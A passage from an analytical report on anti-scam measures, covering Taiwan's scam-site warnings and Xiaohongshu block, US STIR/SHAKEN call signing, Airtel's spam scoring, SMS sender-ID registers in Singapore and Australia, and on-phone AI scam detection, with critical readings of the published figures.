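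Four months after the launch, neither the ministry nor the companies seem to have published how many warnings people saw, how many people then left the site, or how many sites changed address before a warning could appear. Because only some customers get the warnings, researchers could test their effect fairly by comparing losses on confirmed scam sites between Chunghwa broadband plans with the warning and those without it, adjusting for differences between the customers.

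### Wrongful blocks

Blocking a domain blocks every page on it, including harmless ones. This hardly matters when a fake shop has its own domain, but blocking a service that hosts many small shops would cut off all of them. A mistaken or malicious report could also put a genuine seller on the list. Officials check sites before confirming them, which should catch many such cases, but with 33,201 reports in a month they cannot have spent long on each.

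There seems to be no public count of wrongful blocks in Taiwan, so we can't tell whether they are rare. Few people would notice one, because customers who can't open a small shop's website may assume the shop has closed, and the owner may take days to find out why orders have stopped.

A formal block is an administrative decision, which under Taiwan's general rules the website's owner can ordinarily challenge through an administrative appeal and then in court. An appeal does not normally suspend the order, so a seller who wins could still lose weeks of trade. Under the August scheme, the warning page appears before the formal decision. A seller whom officials have wrongly confirmed as a scammer may therefore have no order to appeal against yet, and would have to persuade the ministry or the five companies to remove the warning.

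張 raised a different concern, that shoppers who have learned to fear scams but can't recognise them may also avoid ordinary online purchases. Warning pages could ease that problem if shoppers come to trust that a site without a warning is safe, since they would not have to judge it themselves. But that trust would be dangerous, because a new scam site may be hours old and not yet on any list.

### The block on Xiaohongshu

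The most disputed block is of a whole social network, Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. It is a Chinese app where people share pictures and advice on subjects such as food and fashion, and about three million people in Taiwan used it. On 4 December 2025 the interior ministry ordered a one-year block.

The government gave several reasons for blocking the app. It linked the app to 1,706 fraud cases since 2024, with losses of more than NT$247.7 million (about US$8 million), according to Asia News Network's *Nail designs, food reviews ‘not politically sensitive’*. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan blocks Xiaohongshu amid fraud, security concerns* (2025) reports that the government also cited cybersecurity failures. The company had no office in Taiwan, although the law required one. In October the authorities had asked it to comply with Taiwanese law and received no answer, according to heise's *Taiwan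 blocks popular Chinese lifestyle app RedNote after fraud allegations*.

Kuan-Wei Chen (2025) explains in *Taiwan's Xiaohongshu Ban and the Trilemma of Platform Governance* that the legal basis was the newly amended Article 42 of the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. To use the article, the ministry declared an "emergency event for fraud prevention".

Opposition politicians objected the next day. Focus Taiwan (2025) reported that Cheng Li-wun, who chairs the Kuomintang, the largest opposition party, called the block the start of a "digital Great Wall" and described the app as one of the least political platforms. Huang Jian-hao, a legislator from the same party, asked whether a year-long block was proportionate, according to TVBS News. The free-speech objection applies even if the app did some harm, because the order cut off every user to stop the few who were committing fraud. Roughly one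 case was recorded for every 1,800 users over almost two years. Verfassungsblog's *Taiwan’s Xiaohongshu Ban and Freedom of Expression* (2026) points out that the app had become an important source of everyday information for many younger people.

Critics also accused the government of a double standard. A spokeswoman for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, quoted by the Taiwan Security Monitor, cited Taiwanese media reports of nearly 60,000 fraud cases involving Facebook in 2024 and more than 30,000 so far in 2025. She called the anti-fraud justification a pretext. Beijing has an obvious interest in saying so, but the comparison is sound. Even if all of Taiwan's roughly 23 million people used Facebook, 30,000 cases a year would be more than four times as many per user as Xiaohongshu had.

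The number of cases alone therefore cannot explain why the government blocked this app and not Facebook. The company's refusal to deal with officials is a better argument for the block. Liang Wen-chieh, deputy head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, said the main reason was that Xiaohongshu had appointed no legal representative in Taiwan, so the authorities had nobody to contact about a fraud, according to 三立新聞網's *中國國台辦嗆禁小紅書「數據自編自導」* (2026). A domain block cannot remove individual fraudulent posts. Without the company's help, the government could leave the app alone, pursue the fraudsters individually or try to block the whole app.

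The block was incomplete from the start. Xiaohongshu uses many internet addresses, and Asia News Network found that many people in Taipei could still open the app, though for some it loaded slowly or only in part. Users can also get round the block by switching to a different domain name server or by using a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. Cheng said many people were already asking online how to do this, according to ARY News' *Taiwan opposition says ban of China's Rednote app is censorship* (2025). Workarounds matter little for ordinary scam sites, because people don't try to visit them. But someone who switches to a foreign domain name server to use a popular app can also lose their provider's blocks on fake banks and shops.

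The government says the block has reduced fraud. In August 2026 Liang said that cases involving Xiaohongshu had fallen 72%, from 525 before the block to 145 in the nearly eight months after it, and that losses had fallen about 66%. Eight days earlier the interior minister, Liu Shih-fang, had put the drop in cases at 80%, according to udn科技玩家's *小紅書台灣被禁「詐騙件數降80%」！劉世芳曝對方再不回應「再封鎖1年」* (2026).

Some drop in cases was almost inevitable, since people who cannot open an app are unlikely to meet a scammer on it. The figures do not show that fewer people in Taiwan lost money, because the same scammers could have found victims on Facebook or LINE. Even if the entire drop of 380 cases was prevented fraud, it is small compared with the tens of thousands of Facebook cases. The 145 remaining cases suggest that a fair number of people kept using the app.

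Near the end of the year, the government had still not published the conditions for lifting the block, according to 三立新聞網's *小紅書要解禁了？*. On 30 November 2026, days before the block was due to expire, the interior ministry extended it indefinitely, saying that the company had failed to improve its protections against fraud (New Vision, *Taiwan blocks Chinese app Xiaohongshu indefinitely over fraud*, 2026). An emergency measure with no end date and no published conditions for lifting it is hard to defend as proportionate, even to people who accept the original reasons for it.

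### How many people in Taiwan still meet scams

Most people in Taiwan still come across scams despite these tools. GASA's *State of Scams in Taiwan* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,240 adults, which GASA published with Whoscall. Gogolook is a foundation member of GASA and sells anti-scam services, so both sponsors benefit when the problem looks large. GASA's summary gives these shares of all respondents:

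| In the past year | Share of respondents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Encountered a scam | 75% | 930 |
| Interacted with a scammer | 30% | 372 |
| Lost money or data | 7% | 87 |

The second row conflicts with another figure in the same summary. In the table, the people who interacted are 30% of all respondents, which is 40% of those who had encountered a scam. The other figure is 52% of those who had encountered one, which is 39% of all respondents. GASA does not explain the difference, so either figure could be correct.

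About one adult in 14 probably lost money, or roughly one in 11 of those who encountered a scam, but the wording of the joint release is ambiguous. It says that 75% encountered scams and that "among them" 52% engaged, while 23% lost money as a result. If the 23% referred to everyone who encountered a scam, 17% of adults would have lost money. It more likely refers to the 372 people who interacted, because 23% of them is about 86 people, which matches the 7% in the summary.

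Comparisons with the previous year's survey are unreliable. GASA's *State of Scams in Taiwan Report* (2025) said that 72% of adults had encountered scams and 61% had fallen victim. A fall from 61% to 7% in one year is not credible, so the two surveys must have counted victims differently.

The survey does not compare Whoscall users with other people, so it cannot show whether the app works. It does show that many scams arrive through channels that caller identification does not cover. Email tied with phone calls as the most common channel, at 44% each, and 45% of respondents named LINE among the platforms where they most often encountered scams.

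Only 3% of respondents had reported a scam to the authorities, which limits the blocking system because it depends heavily on public reports. Shame may be one reason, since a third of victims said friends, relatives or others had blamed them.

Among people who had lost money, 45% had lost money more than once in the year. The sample included fewer than 90 such people, so the true share could be ten points higher or lower. Even so, recent victims seem to face a much higher risk than other people. Because of that higher base rate, a detector could warn them more readily without losing as much precision as it would with others.

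## Filters inside telephone networks

A telephone company can filter calls and texts for all its customers, on any phone, without asking them to do anything. Whoscall, by contrast, protects only the people who install it, and Taiwan's warning pages reach only the customers of certain services. The company can check whether a caller has the right to use the number displayed, look for numbers whose activity resembles a spammer's, or restrict who may send texts under a business's name. None of these methods involves listening to the conversation, though some newer phones can do that themselves.

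### How phone companies sign a call

Callers using internet-based equipment can often display a false number on the recipient's screen, which is called spoofing. Spoofing can be innocent, as when a clinic's staff call from several lines but display the main number. It also lets a scammer display a bank's number.

In the United States, most phone companies must use STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for signing calls digitally. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone companies, describes the process in its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). When a customer places a call, the customer's phone company assesses how much it knows about the customer and their right to use the number. It puts the number and its level of confidence into a digital token, signs the token with a secret key, and attaches it to the message that sets up the call. Any companies in between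 pass the token along. The receiving company uses the matching public key to confirm who signed the token and that nobody has altered it. Its software can then use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

The originating company chooses one of three levels:

- **A:** The company put the call onto the network, can identify the customer, and has verified that the customer may use the number.
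- **B:** The company put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the customer's right to the number.
- **C:** The company cannot vouch for the customer or the number, often because the call came from abroad.

A company can sign calls only if it has a certificate that ties its key to its name. To get a certificate, it must file a revenue form with the FCC, hold a company number, and appear in the FCC's database of companies with plans against robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded or computer-generated voice). The FCC complains that these steps do not establish whether a company is legitimate.

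An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), can revoke a company's right to sign calls. By May 2026, the only companies whose right it had permanently revoked on its own initiative were those that had failed to pay their fees or to report the revenue used to calculate them. It told the FCC that other companies had corrected their signing after complaints. STI-GA also acts on FCC orders, which led it to remove and add many companies in 2025, according to its *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026).

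### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows which phone company vouches for the number, but not what the caller intends. A scammer who rents a number through a shell company can qualify for level A in the same way as a legitimate business, because the scammer is authorized to use the number. In October 2025 the FCC acknowledged that authentication often doesn't show people who is calling, and proposed that phone companies also give them an accurate caller name.

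Level A should at least rule out spoofing, but phone companies often award it wrongly. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom relied on its customer's assurance about the numbers and gave level A to 3,978 spoofed calls that carried an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. The FCC also cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had level A or B.

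Nobody can have the right to use an invalid phone number. Transaction Network Services (TNS), which analyses calls for phone companies, told the FCC that in the first half of 2025 some of the largest phone companies gave level A to about 8% of calls from such numbers, and smaller companies gave it to 57%.

Some of these errors are probably deliberate, but others happen because the originating company lacks the information it needs. A business may get its number from one company and place its calls through another, which has no record of who holds the number, or a reseller may stand between the phone company and the caller. The standard lets each company decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number. In May 2026 the FCC proposed two acceptable kinds of proof: the company assigned the number itself, or the customer presents a certificate from the company that did.

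The FCC does not seem to have adopted that proposal yet, but on 19 November 2026 it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). The new rules also require extra certifications from internet-calling companies before they can get numbers directly (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). Unlike signing, rules like these could make it harder for scammers to obtain genuine numbers.

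Stricter identity checks would affect honest customers too. Another FCC plan would make phone companies collect a name, physical address, government identification number and second phone number from every new or renewing customer. Sixteen groups warned that this would undermine privacy (Bode 2026, *shaken/stir*). For example, someone hiding from a violent partner might no longer be able to buy a phone anonymously.

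A signature has some value even when the caller is a scammer, because it identifies a company that handled the call, which gives investigators a place to start.

### How many calls arrive signed

Only about half of US calls still have a signature when they reach the receiving company. The best recent figures come from TransNexus, which sells anti-robocall software and collects data from hundreds of phone companies that use it, though these companies may not be typical of the industry. According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8% of the calls these companies received that month arrived signed, the highest share TransNexus has recorded. The share was 44.4% in December 2025 (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*).

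Many signatures are lost on the way because the tokens travel only over internet-based networks and disappear when a call crosses older equipment. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* reports that eight of the organisations that commented to the FCC on how well the system works raised this problem. Large companies have mostly replaced that equipment. TNS (2025) found that 84% of calls between the largest US companies were signed and verified in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% in a comparison involving smaller companies. A missing signature is poor grounds for suspicion because so many ordinary calls lack one.

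The level is more informative, as the August figures show:

| Level | Share of all calls received | Share of these that were robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The levels add up to 47.5% of calls, and TransNexus does not explain why this is less than the 54.8% that arrived signed.

A level-C call was about five times as likely to be a robocall as a level-A call. Even so, a company that blocked every level-C call would stop about 12 other calls for every robocall. Trusting every level-A call would let through about 39% of the robocalls in the table, because level A is so common. Robocalls are also an imperfect measure of scams, since some robocalls are legal and many scammers dial by hand.

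Which company signed a call may be more useful to know than the level it assigned. TransNexus examined the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed. These ten gave level A to 71% of their calls, nearly the same share as in the whole table. But 69% of their level-C calls were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of level-C calls overall. A receiving company can therefore learn to distrust particular signers, whatever level they assign.

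Scammers can also use a SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards and places calls through them, to get round signing. Each call comes from a genuine mobile number, so the phone company may properly give it level A. In its 2026 report, TNS cites SIM boxes as one reason level A has become less trustworthy.

Singapore has reduced one kind of spoofing with a simpler rule. Since December 2022, its phone companies have blocked spoofed calls from abroad that display a local number. In the first nine months of 2022, about 700 million calls from abroad displayed Singapore's country code, according to the regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). In the same months of 2023 there were 18 million, and the companies blocked 12 million of them that they judged to be spoofed. Most of the drop therefore came from callers abandoning the method. They could still call from foreign numbers,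 so the drop does not measure how many scams the rule prevented.

### Airtel's scoring of calling patterns

A signature cannot expose a scammer who uses a genuine number, but the scammer's calling habits might. In September 2024, Bharti Airtel, one of India's largest phone companies, launched a service that scores phone numbers by how they are used. The company turned it on automatically for its customers, free of charge and with no app needed (Airtel, 2024).

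According to GSMA's *Airtel*, the system measures how many calls and texts a number sends in a given time, how its incoming calls compare with its outgoing ones, how often its SIM card moves to another phone, and whether its locations are unusual. Most people both make and receive calls, so a number that makes hundreds of calls a day, seldom receives one and keeps moving between phones looks more like a spammer's. When the system flags a number, the customer sees a warning and decides whether to answer.

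This method needs no access to what people say, and it works even when nobody has reported the number. But like a blocklist, it can miss new numbers, because they have no history to score. A scammer who makes only a few long calls a day may also go undetected. Hospitals, schools and couriers may be mistaken for spammers, because they can make many short calls and receive few.

In the two years to September 2026, Airtel flagged 98.4 billion calls and 4.4 billion texts. Like Google's monthly total for Android, these figures count suspected spam, not confirmed scams. The published figures for texts are also inconsistent. GSMA reports that the system examines 1.5 billion texts a day and flags 1.5% of them, which would be more than 22 million a day, but Airtel's two-year total averages only about 6 million a day.

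The number of Airtel customers answering spam calls fell by 12% in the first two and a half months, according to TelecomTalk's *Airtel Says Flagged 8 Billion Spam Calls with AI Solution*. If the warnings caused the drop, their effect was modest, since nearly nine in ten of the people who would have answered still did. The figure may understate the benefit, because some people who answered may have been more careful during the call.

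In May 2025 Airtel added a second filter that stops customers' devices from loading websites it classifies as fraudulent. It works through the domain name system, as Taiwan's blocks do, and acts when someone opens a link, so it also covers links in messaging apps whose contents the phone company cannot read. The list of bad sites is updated every 24 hours, which is slow for fake shops that change address within hours, but the system also scores each site when someone clicks.

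Airtel (2025) claims that the two filters have sharply reduced losses. It cites data from the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the home ministry. Losses on Airtel's network were 68.7% lower in June 2025 than in September 2024, and cybercrime incidents were 14.3% lower.

Those two figures call for caution because together they imply that the average loss per incident fell by nearly two thirds. A spam warning should mainly reduce the number of people deceived, and there is no obvious reason why it would make each remaining loss so much smaller. A few very large losses in September 2024 could have produced the same pattern. The data also compare only two months and, like KT's loss estimate, have no comparison group.

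*Airtel flags 71 billion spam calls since AI filter rollout* reports that Airtel's chief regulatory officer later used the ministry's data to make a different claim, that Airtel customers experienced 70% fewer scams than people on other networks. This comparison would be better evidence, although the customers of different companies may not be alike. The ministry does not seem to have published it, so outsiders cannot check whether it adjusted for such differences, or whether the officer was misdescribing the earlier 68.7% fall.

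### Registers of sender names

Businesses can send texts that display a name, such as "AusPost", instead of a phone number. Without controls, a scammer can enter the same name in a bulk-texting service. Phones often group messages by sender name, so the fake text may appear below the business's genuine ones.

Singapore tried a small register of text-message sender names in August 2021 and opened a larger, voluntary one in March 2022. Once an organisation registered its name, phone companies blocked texts from anyone else who used it. By August 2022, more than 120 organisations had joined, according to IMDA (2022). Scammers could still imitate an organisation that had not joined, or invent a new name that looked official.

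On 31 January 2023, Singapore began requiring every organisation that sends texts under a name to register the name. It must also send the texts through a bulk-texting company licensed by IMDA (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *IMDA to implement full SMS Sender ID registration from 31 January 2023*). Phone companies replace unregistered names with "Likely-SCAM". The message still arrives, so IMDA's *Anti Scam Measures* compares this to a spam folder.

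Australia's compulsory register of SMS sender names began on 1 July 2026. A phone company that registers a name for a customer must verify that the customer has a legitimate reason to use it, such as a matching business name or trademark, according to the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA). The rules also restrict names that could mislead people, using criteria given in ACMA (2025). Phone companies replace unregistered names with "Unverified", and these messages all appear in a single thread on the recipient's phone. Courts can order a company to pay a penalty of up to A$250,000 for each breach of the rules, according to ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026).

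| | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory since | 31 January 2023 | 1 July 2026 |
| Label for an unregistered name | "Likely-SCAM" | "Unverified" |
| Registrations | Close to 4,000 organisations (December 2023) | More than 17,000 names (June 2026) |

The registers do not cover every text. Australia's rules exempt texts from ordinary phone numbers and do not apply to WhatsApp or other messaging apps, as ACMA warns the public. In Singapore, police warned in February 2026 of scam texts sent to travellers under the name "LTA", which the Land Transport Authority no longer used. There had been at least 16 cases, with losses of more than S$32,000 (about US$25,000), according to The Online Citizen's *Public warned of LTA and Royal Malaysia Police phishing scams targeting travellers* (2026). It is unclear how these texts got past Singapore's register. One possibility is a fake base station,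 a transmitter that imitates a phone mast and sends texts straight to nearby phones.

### What happened to scam texts

Scams by text fell sharply in both countries, but other changes make it hard to credit the registers with the whole drop.

In Singapore, text scams fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, according to IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS*. The voluntary register opened between those two quarters, but IMDA had hurried to open it because text scams were surging. The comparison therefore starts from an unusually bad period, and some of the fall might have happened anyway. Compared with 2021 as a whole, the change was smaller. Text scams made up 10% of all scam reports that year and about 8% in the second quarter of 2022.

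IMDA reported a further 70% drop within three months of registration becoming compulsory, but did not specify the comparison period. On 31 October 2022, three months before the register became compulsory, phone companies had also begun filtering texts with malicious links. Both measures probably helped, since they target different parts of the scam, but the published figures cannot show how much each contributed.

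In Australia, most of the fall in reported text scams came before the register was compulsory. The government's scam-reporting service received 77,365 reports of text scams in 2024 and 29,058 in 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*. Complaints to ACMA about scam texts, a separate and much smaller count, fell from 334 in the year to June 2024 to 87 in the following year (ACMA, 2026). A real fall is more likely because both counts dropped, though people may also have grown tired of reporting.

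A voluntary Australian register already protected some well-known names during those years. Phone companies were also blocking scam texts, and reported blocking more than 45 million in the first three months of 2026. Scammers may also have moved to messaging apps. Text scams were already declining before July 2026, so any comparison with the period after that date will need to allow for the earlier decline.

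Researchers could test the register's effect by comparing scam texts that display a name with those that display an ordinary phone number. The register affects only the first kind. If scams under false names fell much faster than the others after July, the register would be the most likely cause. If scams from ordinary numbers rose at the same time, some scammers had probably changed how they sent their texts. ACMA does not seem to have published such figures in the first five months.

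Even a register that stopped every fake sender name could now prevent only a small share of scams in Singapore. Scammers first approached victims through online platforms in 89.0% of cases in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*.

### Legitimate callers with a bad label

A register produces predictable false alarms because it labels every organisation that has not registered. In Australia, doctors' practices were an early concern. newsGP's *Sender ID registration deadline nears* warned practices that their texts would appear in the same thread as spam unless they registered. TelcoNews Australia pointed out that patients might then ignore messages about appointments or collecting medicine.

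A scam text in the shared thread may also look more trustworthy if it appears just below a genuine clinic reminder that the patient recognises.

Some businesses learn that their texts are labelled "Unverified" only when customers tell them, according to *Australia*, a help page from the bulk-texting company Sinch. A business can fix this at any time by registering its name through its phone company or texting provider. Until then, it can text from an ordinary phone number, which avoids the label but makes it harder for customers to tell who is writing. Registration may be harder for organisations without an Australian business number. The names of a foreign phone company's customers will also appear as "Unverified" unless the company has partnered with an approved Australian one.

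Regulators have dealt with these errors by labelling texts instead of blocking them. ACMA acknowledges that an "Unverified" message may come from a legitimate business, and says that labelling gives businesses time to register. Commsrisk reported that Singapore originally planned to start blocking unregistered names after six months, but the label remains in place "until further notice", according to SureSMS's *SMS Rules for Singapore*. While many legitimate senders remain unregistered, labelling is safer than blocking because a patient can still read a mislabelled reminder. "Unverified" is also a more accurate label for an unregistered clinic than "Likely-SCAM", which wrongly suggests that the clinic is dishonest.

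In the United States, phone companies can give legitimate callers a low level. A business that gets its number from one company and calls through another may receive level B even if it has the right to use the number. Convo, which provides sign-language interpreters for phone calls, told the FCC that its deaf users' calls might receive level C, leading other companies to block them or label them as spam. Those users could do little to improve the level themselves.

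The FCC has asked whether it should forbid companies to block or label calls with level A. Such a rule would protect many honest callers, but also the large share of robocalls that carry level A. It would make sense only once phone companies assign the level much more reliably. The FCC already requires companies to make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency centres, and allows them to block a call to 911 only if they know without doubt that it is unlawful.

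US rules also require phone companies that block calls to provide a contact point for callers who believe their calls were blocked by mistake. Callers must first discover the block, and may then have to contact several companies, because each makes its own blocking decisions.

Airtel offers businesses a service that displays their verified name during a call, partly to prevent wrongful spam warnings. The service may help a bank or a large courier company, but not a private person whose number the filter has flagged. GSMA's account of the filter doesn't describe a way for such a person to appeal.

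Airtel does not seem to have published a false-alarm rate. Its system examines 2.4 billion calls a day and flags about 4% of them, or 96 million, so even a very low rate would affect many callers. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless calls, it would mislabel more than two million calls a day, and about 2% of its warnings would be wrong. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, it would mislabel about 23 million a day, and roughly a quarter of its warnings would be wrong.

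No measured false-alarm rate seems to be public for the Singaporean or Australian register either. Australia could produce at least a rough estimate. Phone companies must report to the regulator every quarter on complaints about the register and on the messages they disrupted, according to ACMA's *Become a participating telco*. Complaints alone would miss most errors, since many businesses never learn that customers ignored their texts. Checking a random sample of "Unverified" messages would show what share came from legitimate senders.

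## Scam detection that runs on the phone

A scammer who uses a genuine number and makes only a few long calls a day can get past the filters in the telephone network. But the conversation reveals the scam, and some phones now analyse that too. Google describes how Majik B., an IT professional in California, answered a call that appeared to come from his bank. The number looked right, and the caller knew his name and address. During the call, his Google Pixel phone displayed a scam warning. He hung up, opened his bank's app and found no fraudulent charge. Google chose a case in which the warning was right and came in time, and it is much harder to find out how often that happens.

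### Google's Scam Detection

Google's feature has one version for calls and another for text messages. Neither examines conversations with people in the user's contacts.

The call version follows a conversation as it happens and looks for patterns that Google associates with fraud. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* gives the example of a caller who asks for payment in gift cards to complete a delivery. The Pixel 9 and later phones use Gemini Nano, a small language model, while older Pixels use simpler models. Google said in 2025 that Gemini Nano had outperformed the others in its tests, but gave no figures.

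When the software detects a likely scam, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a notification. The user can tap "End call" to hang up or "Not a scam" to dismiss the alert. The phone stores no audio or transcript and sends none to Google. This protects privacy but makes mistakes harder to count, because nobody can later check whether a warning was right.

The phone also beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes after that, so both people know the feature is on. A scammer who hears the beep may give up or suggest continuing on WhatsApp.

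The message version checks ordinary texts and RCS, a newer standard that many phones use instead of SMS. CyberScoop lists fake road tolls, cryptocurrency offers and technical support among the scams it covers. On some recent phones, Gemini Nano also looks for job-offer and romance scams, in which the scammer may spend weeks gaining the victim's trust. The user can dismiss a warning or report and block the sender. If the user reports the sender, the phone shares the sender's details and recent messages with Google and the phone companies. Otherwise the messages stay on the phone.

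Google turns scam detection on by default for messages but not for calls. It explains that call audio is more fleeting than messages, which the phone stores anyway, so users should decide whether software may listen. As a result, people who have never heard of the feature get no warnings about calls, where a scammer can pressure them and they have less time to think.

| Version | Default | Countries | Phones |
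|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | Off | United States | Pixel 6 and later, Samsung Galaxy S26 series |
| Calls | Off | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Singapore, Spain, United Kingdom | Pixel 9 and later, except the cheaper 9a and 10a |
| Messages | On | More than 20 | Phones with Google Messages |
| Messages, with Gemini Nano | On | United States, Canada, United Kingdom | Pixel 10 series and some other recent phones |

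Google's help page still describes the call version as exclusive to Pixels, although Google has announced it for the Galaxy S26. Taiwan is not on the list of places where the call version is available.

Google's total of 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month counts every block and alert on Android, so it doesn't show how well Scam Detection works. Google gave the same rounded total in October 2025, before it brought the call version to Samsung phones. It also says Scam Detection helps "millions of users", but doesn't separate calls from messages. It does not seem to have published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for either version.

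### South Korea's call detectors

All three South Korean mobile operators offer live call detection. LG Uplus launched its detector in November 2024 as part of a call app, ixi-O. KT followed in January 2025 with software that turns speech into text and uses a small language model to look for statements related to financial fraud, according to Mobile World Live's *KT trials voice phishing detection*. SK Telecom added a detector to its phone app, Adot Phone, in December 2025, as Financial News' *SKT* (2025) reported.

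KT has published the most figures. Its detector analysed about 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025 with 91.6% accuracy, according to Financial News. Like KT's earlier figure, this one may cover only flagged calls that KT could verify. Of the 1,528 calls behind the earlier figure, 392 matched the police's blacklist or involved someone posing as a police officer or prosecutor, according to Commsrisk. Neither figure measures how many harmless calls KT flagged. If the detector flagged one in 1,000 harmless calls, it would have raised more than 14,000 false alarms in six months.

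LG Uplus's detector has flagged an average of 2,000 suspicious calls a month, according to GSMA. That total includes any false alarms, so there cannot have been many. But a detector that flags so few calls may miss a lot of scams.

The operators have since added ways to judge the caller's voice. In July 2025 KT began comparing callers' voices with recordings of known phone scammers, which South Korea's National Forensic Service supplies. The other two operators now do the same. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, spent ten months reviewing the design with KT and the forensic service. In the design, developers extract features of a criminal's voice that can't be used to reconstruct the recording, and the comparison takes place only on the customer's phone. The operators needed an exemption from the usual rules to use the voices.

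By September 2026 the phones had given 5,782 of these voice warnings, according to ZDNet Korea. That is about 400 a month since KT began, while South Korea recorded 23,360 cases of voice phishing in 2025. The method can recognise only scammers whose voices the forensic service already has, so it works much like a blocklist. It may be harder to evade than a list of phone numbers, since a voice is harder to change than a SIM card, though AI voice software is making voices easier to change.

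KT and LG Uplus therefore also look for synthetic voices. LG Uplus found more than 5,500 calls with manipulated voices within a month of launching this check, and GSMA reports that the technology prevented an estimated 290 billion won in losses. If the estimate refers to those calls, it is hard to believe, because all phone scams in South Korea cost victims about 107 billion won a month in the first half of 2025. The estimate also works out at about 53 million won per call, almost exactly the average loss per recorded case that year. LG Uplus may have multiplied the number of calls by that average, which would assume that everyone who received such a call would otherwise have lost the average amount. Most people who receive a scam call lose nothing, and some of the calls may not have been scams, since businesses also use synthetic voices for routine calls.

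KT released a third version of its detector in November 2026. It also considers the caller's speaking speed and tone, and it gives the user reasons for a warning, according to 차 (2026), in *KT, AI로 보이스피싱 잡는다…고객보호 브랜드 ‘안심365’ 선봬*. The reasons may be the more useful addition, because a user who learns that the caller asked for a transfer to a "safe account" can judge whether the warning makes sense instead of having to take it on trust. The announcement included no accuracy figure, although KT had aimed for more than 95% with the previous version.

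Reporting a spam call can help protect other people. Since 30 September 2026, SK Telecom customers have been able to report spam calls from Adot Phone to the Korea Internet & Security Agency, which identifies numbers for operators to block. The agency received about 1,300 reports in the first month (최, 2026, *SKT 에이닷 음성스팸 신고 '1300건'*). It had often struggled to analyse earlier reports because people had not recorded the call or had not attached the recording.

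A detector on the phone also depends on the phone being free of malicious software. GSMA describes Korean scams in which the victim first installs an app that redirects calls, so a victim who dials the police reaches the criminals. LG Uplus looks for phones that have contacted the criminals' servers and warns their owners through the messaging app KakaoTalk, because the malicious app can intercept and delete ordinary texts. LG Uplus alerted about 3,000 customers in the first four weeks.

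### Samsung's plans for calls in other apps

Samsung phones in South Korea already check ordinary calls for scams, but a scammer can avoid the check by calling through WhatsApp or LINE. Samsung appears to be extending the check to such apps. *Samsung prepares Scam Detection and deepfake alerts for calls on WhatsApp* (Siddiqui and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that test software from November 2026 contains code for checking calls in 14 other apps, including WhatsApp, LINE, KakaoTalk, Telegram and Signal. The phone would warn the user if the conversation resembled a known scam, or if the voice matched a known scammer's or had been altered by AI.

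Samsung has not announced the feature and may never release it. The code suggests South Korea would get it first. The final list of apps could be shorter.

The analysis would take place on the phone, where software can check encrypted calls that no network filter can. Encryption keeps a phone company from hearing a WhatsApp call, but the phone has to decrypt the sound to play it.

The code includes a notification that reads "Check call for scams?", with a button to start. If users have to tap that button during every call, this could limit the benefit, because the people most likely to tap it are those who already have doubts. Taiwan's forwarding bots have the same weakness.

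### What small models miss

A phone has much less memory and computing power than a server. In the test by Wang and colleagues described in the first section, models small enough for a phone were much less accurate than large models on servers. The best small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, caught every scam when it could reason before answering, and 70% of its warnings were correct, but it caught only half of the scams when it had to answer at once. Reasoning uses battery power and takes time, and some scammers need only a few minutes on a call to obtain a password.

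The researchers had not trained these small models to recognise scams, whereas KT and LG Uplus have trained theirs. Training can close much of the gap. In *ORACLE*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the same small model to spot scams from what people do in their apps over days or weeks, such as joining a job group, installing an unfamiliar app and then sending money. They built their test by mixing events from victims' reports into records of ordinary phone use. The small model typically raised its first alert earlier in a scam than GPT-5.1, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025, but GPT-5.1 caught more scams. Their false-alarm rates were similar, at 14.8% for the small model and 13.9% for GPT-5.1.

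Both rates are far too high for everyday use. The test records contain about 96 events over 15 days, and the software makes a new judgement after every five events. At the 14.8% rate, a person who met no scams would get a false alert every five or six days. Most people use their phones much more than the test records show, so they would get false alerts more often.

Small models may also struggle with long conversations. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) tested detectors on 83 real exchanges with romance scammers, half of them longer than 469 messages. A detector that read only the last six messages recognised 40 of the exchanges as scams. Another, which kept a running summary, recognised all 83, usually by the sixth message, but it used a model with 671 billion parameters, which no phone could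 run. With a 72-billion-parameter model, still too big for a phone, it recognised 82 but needed 15 messages on average, compared with nine for the larger model.

Every conversation in that collection was a scam, so a detector that flagged every friendly stranger would also have scored 100%. The perfect score therefore doesn't show whether this detector can tell scammers from harmless strangers.

### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

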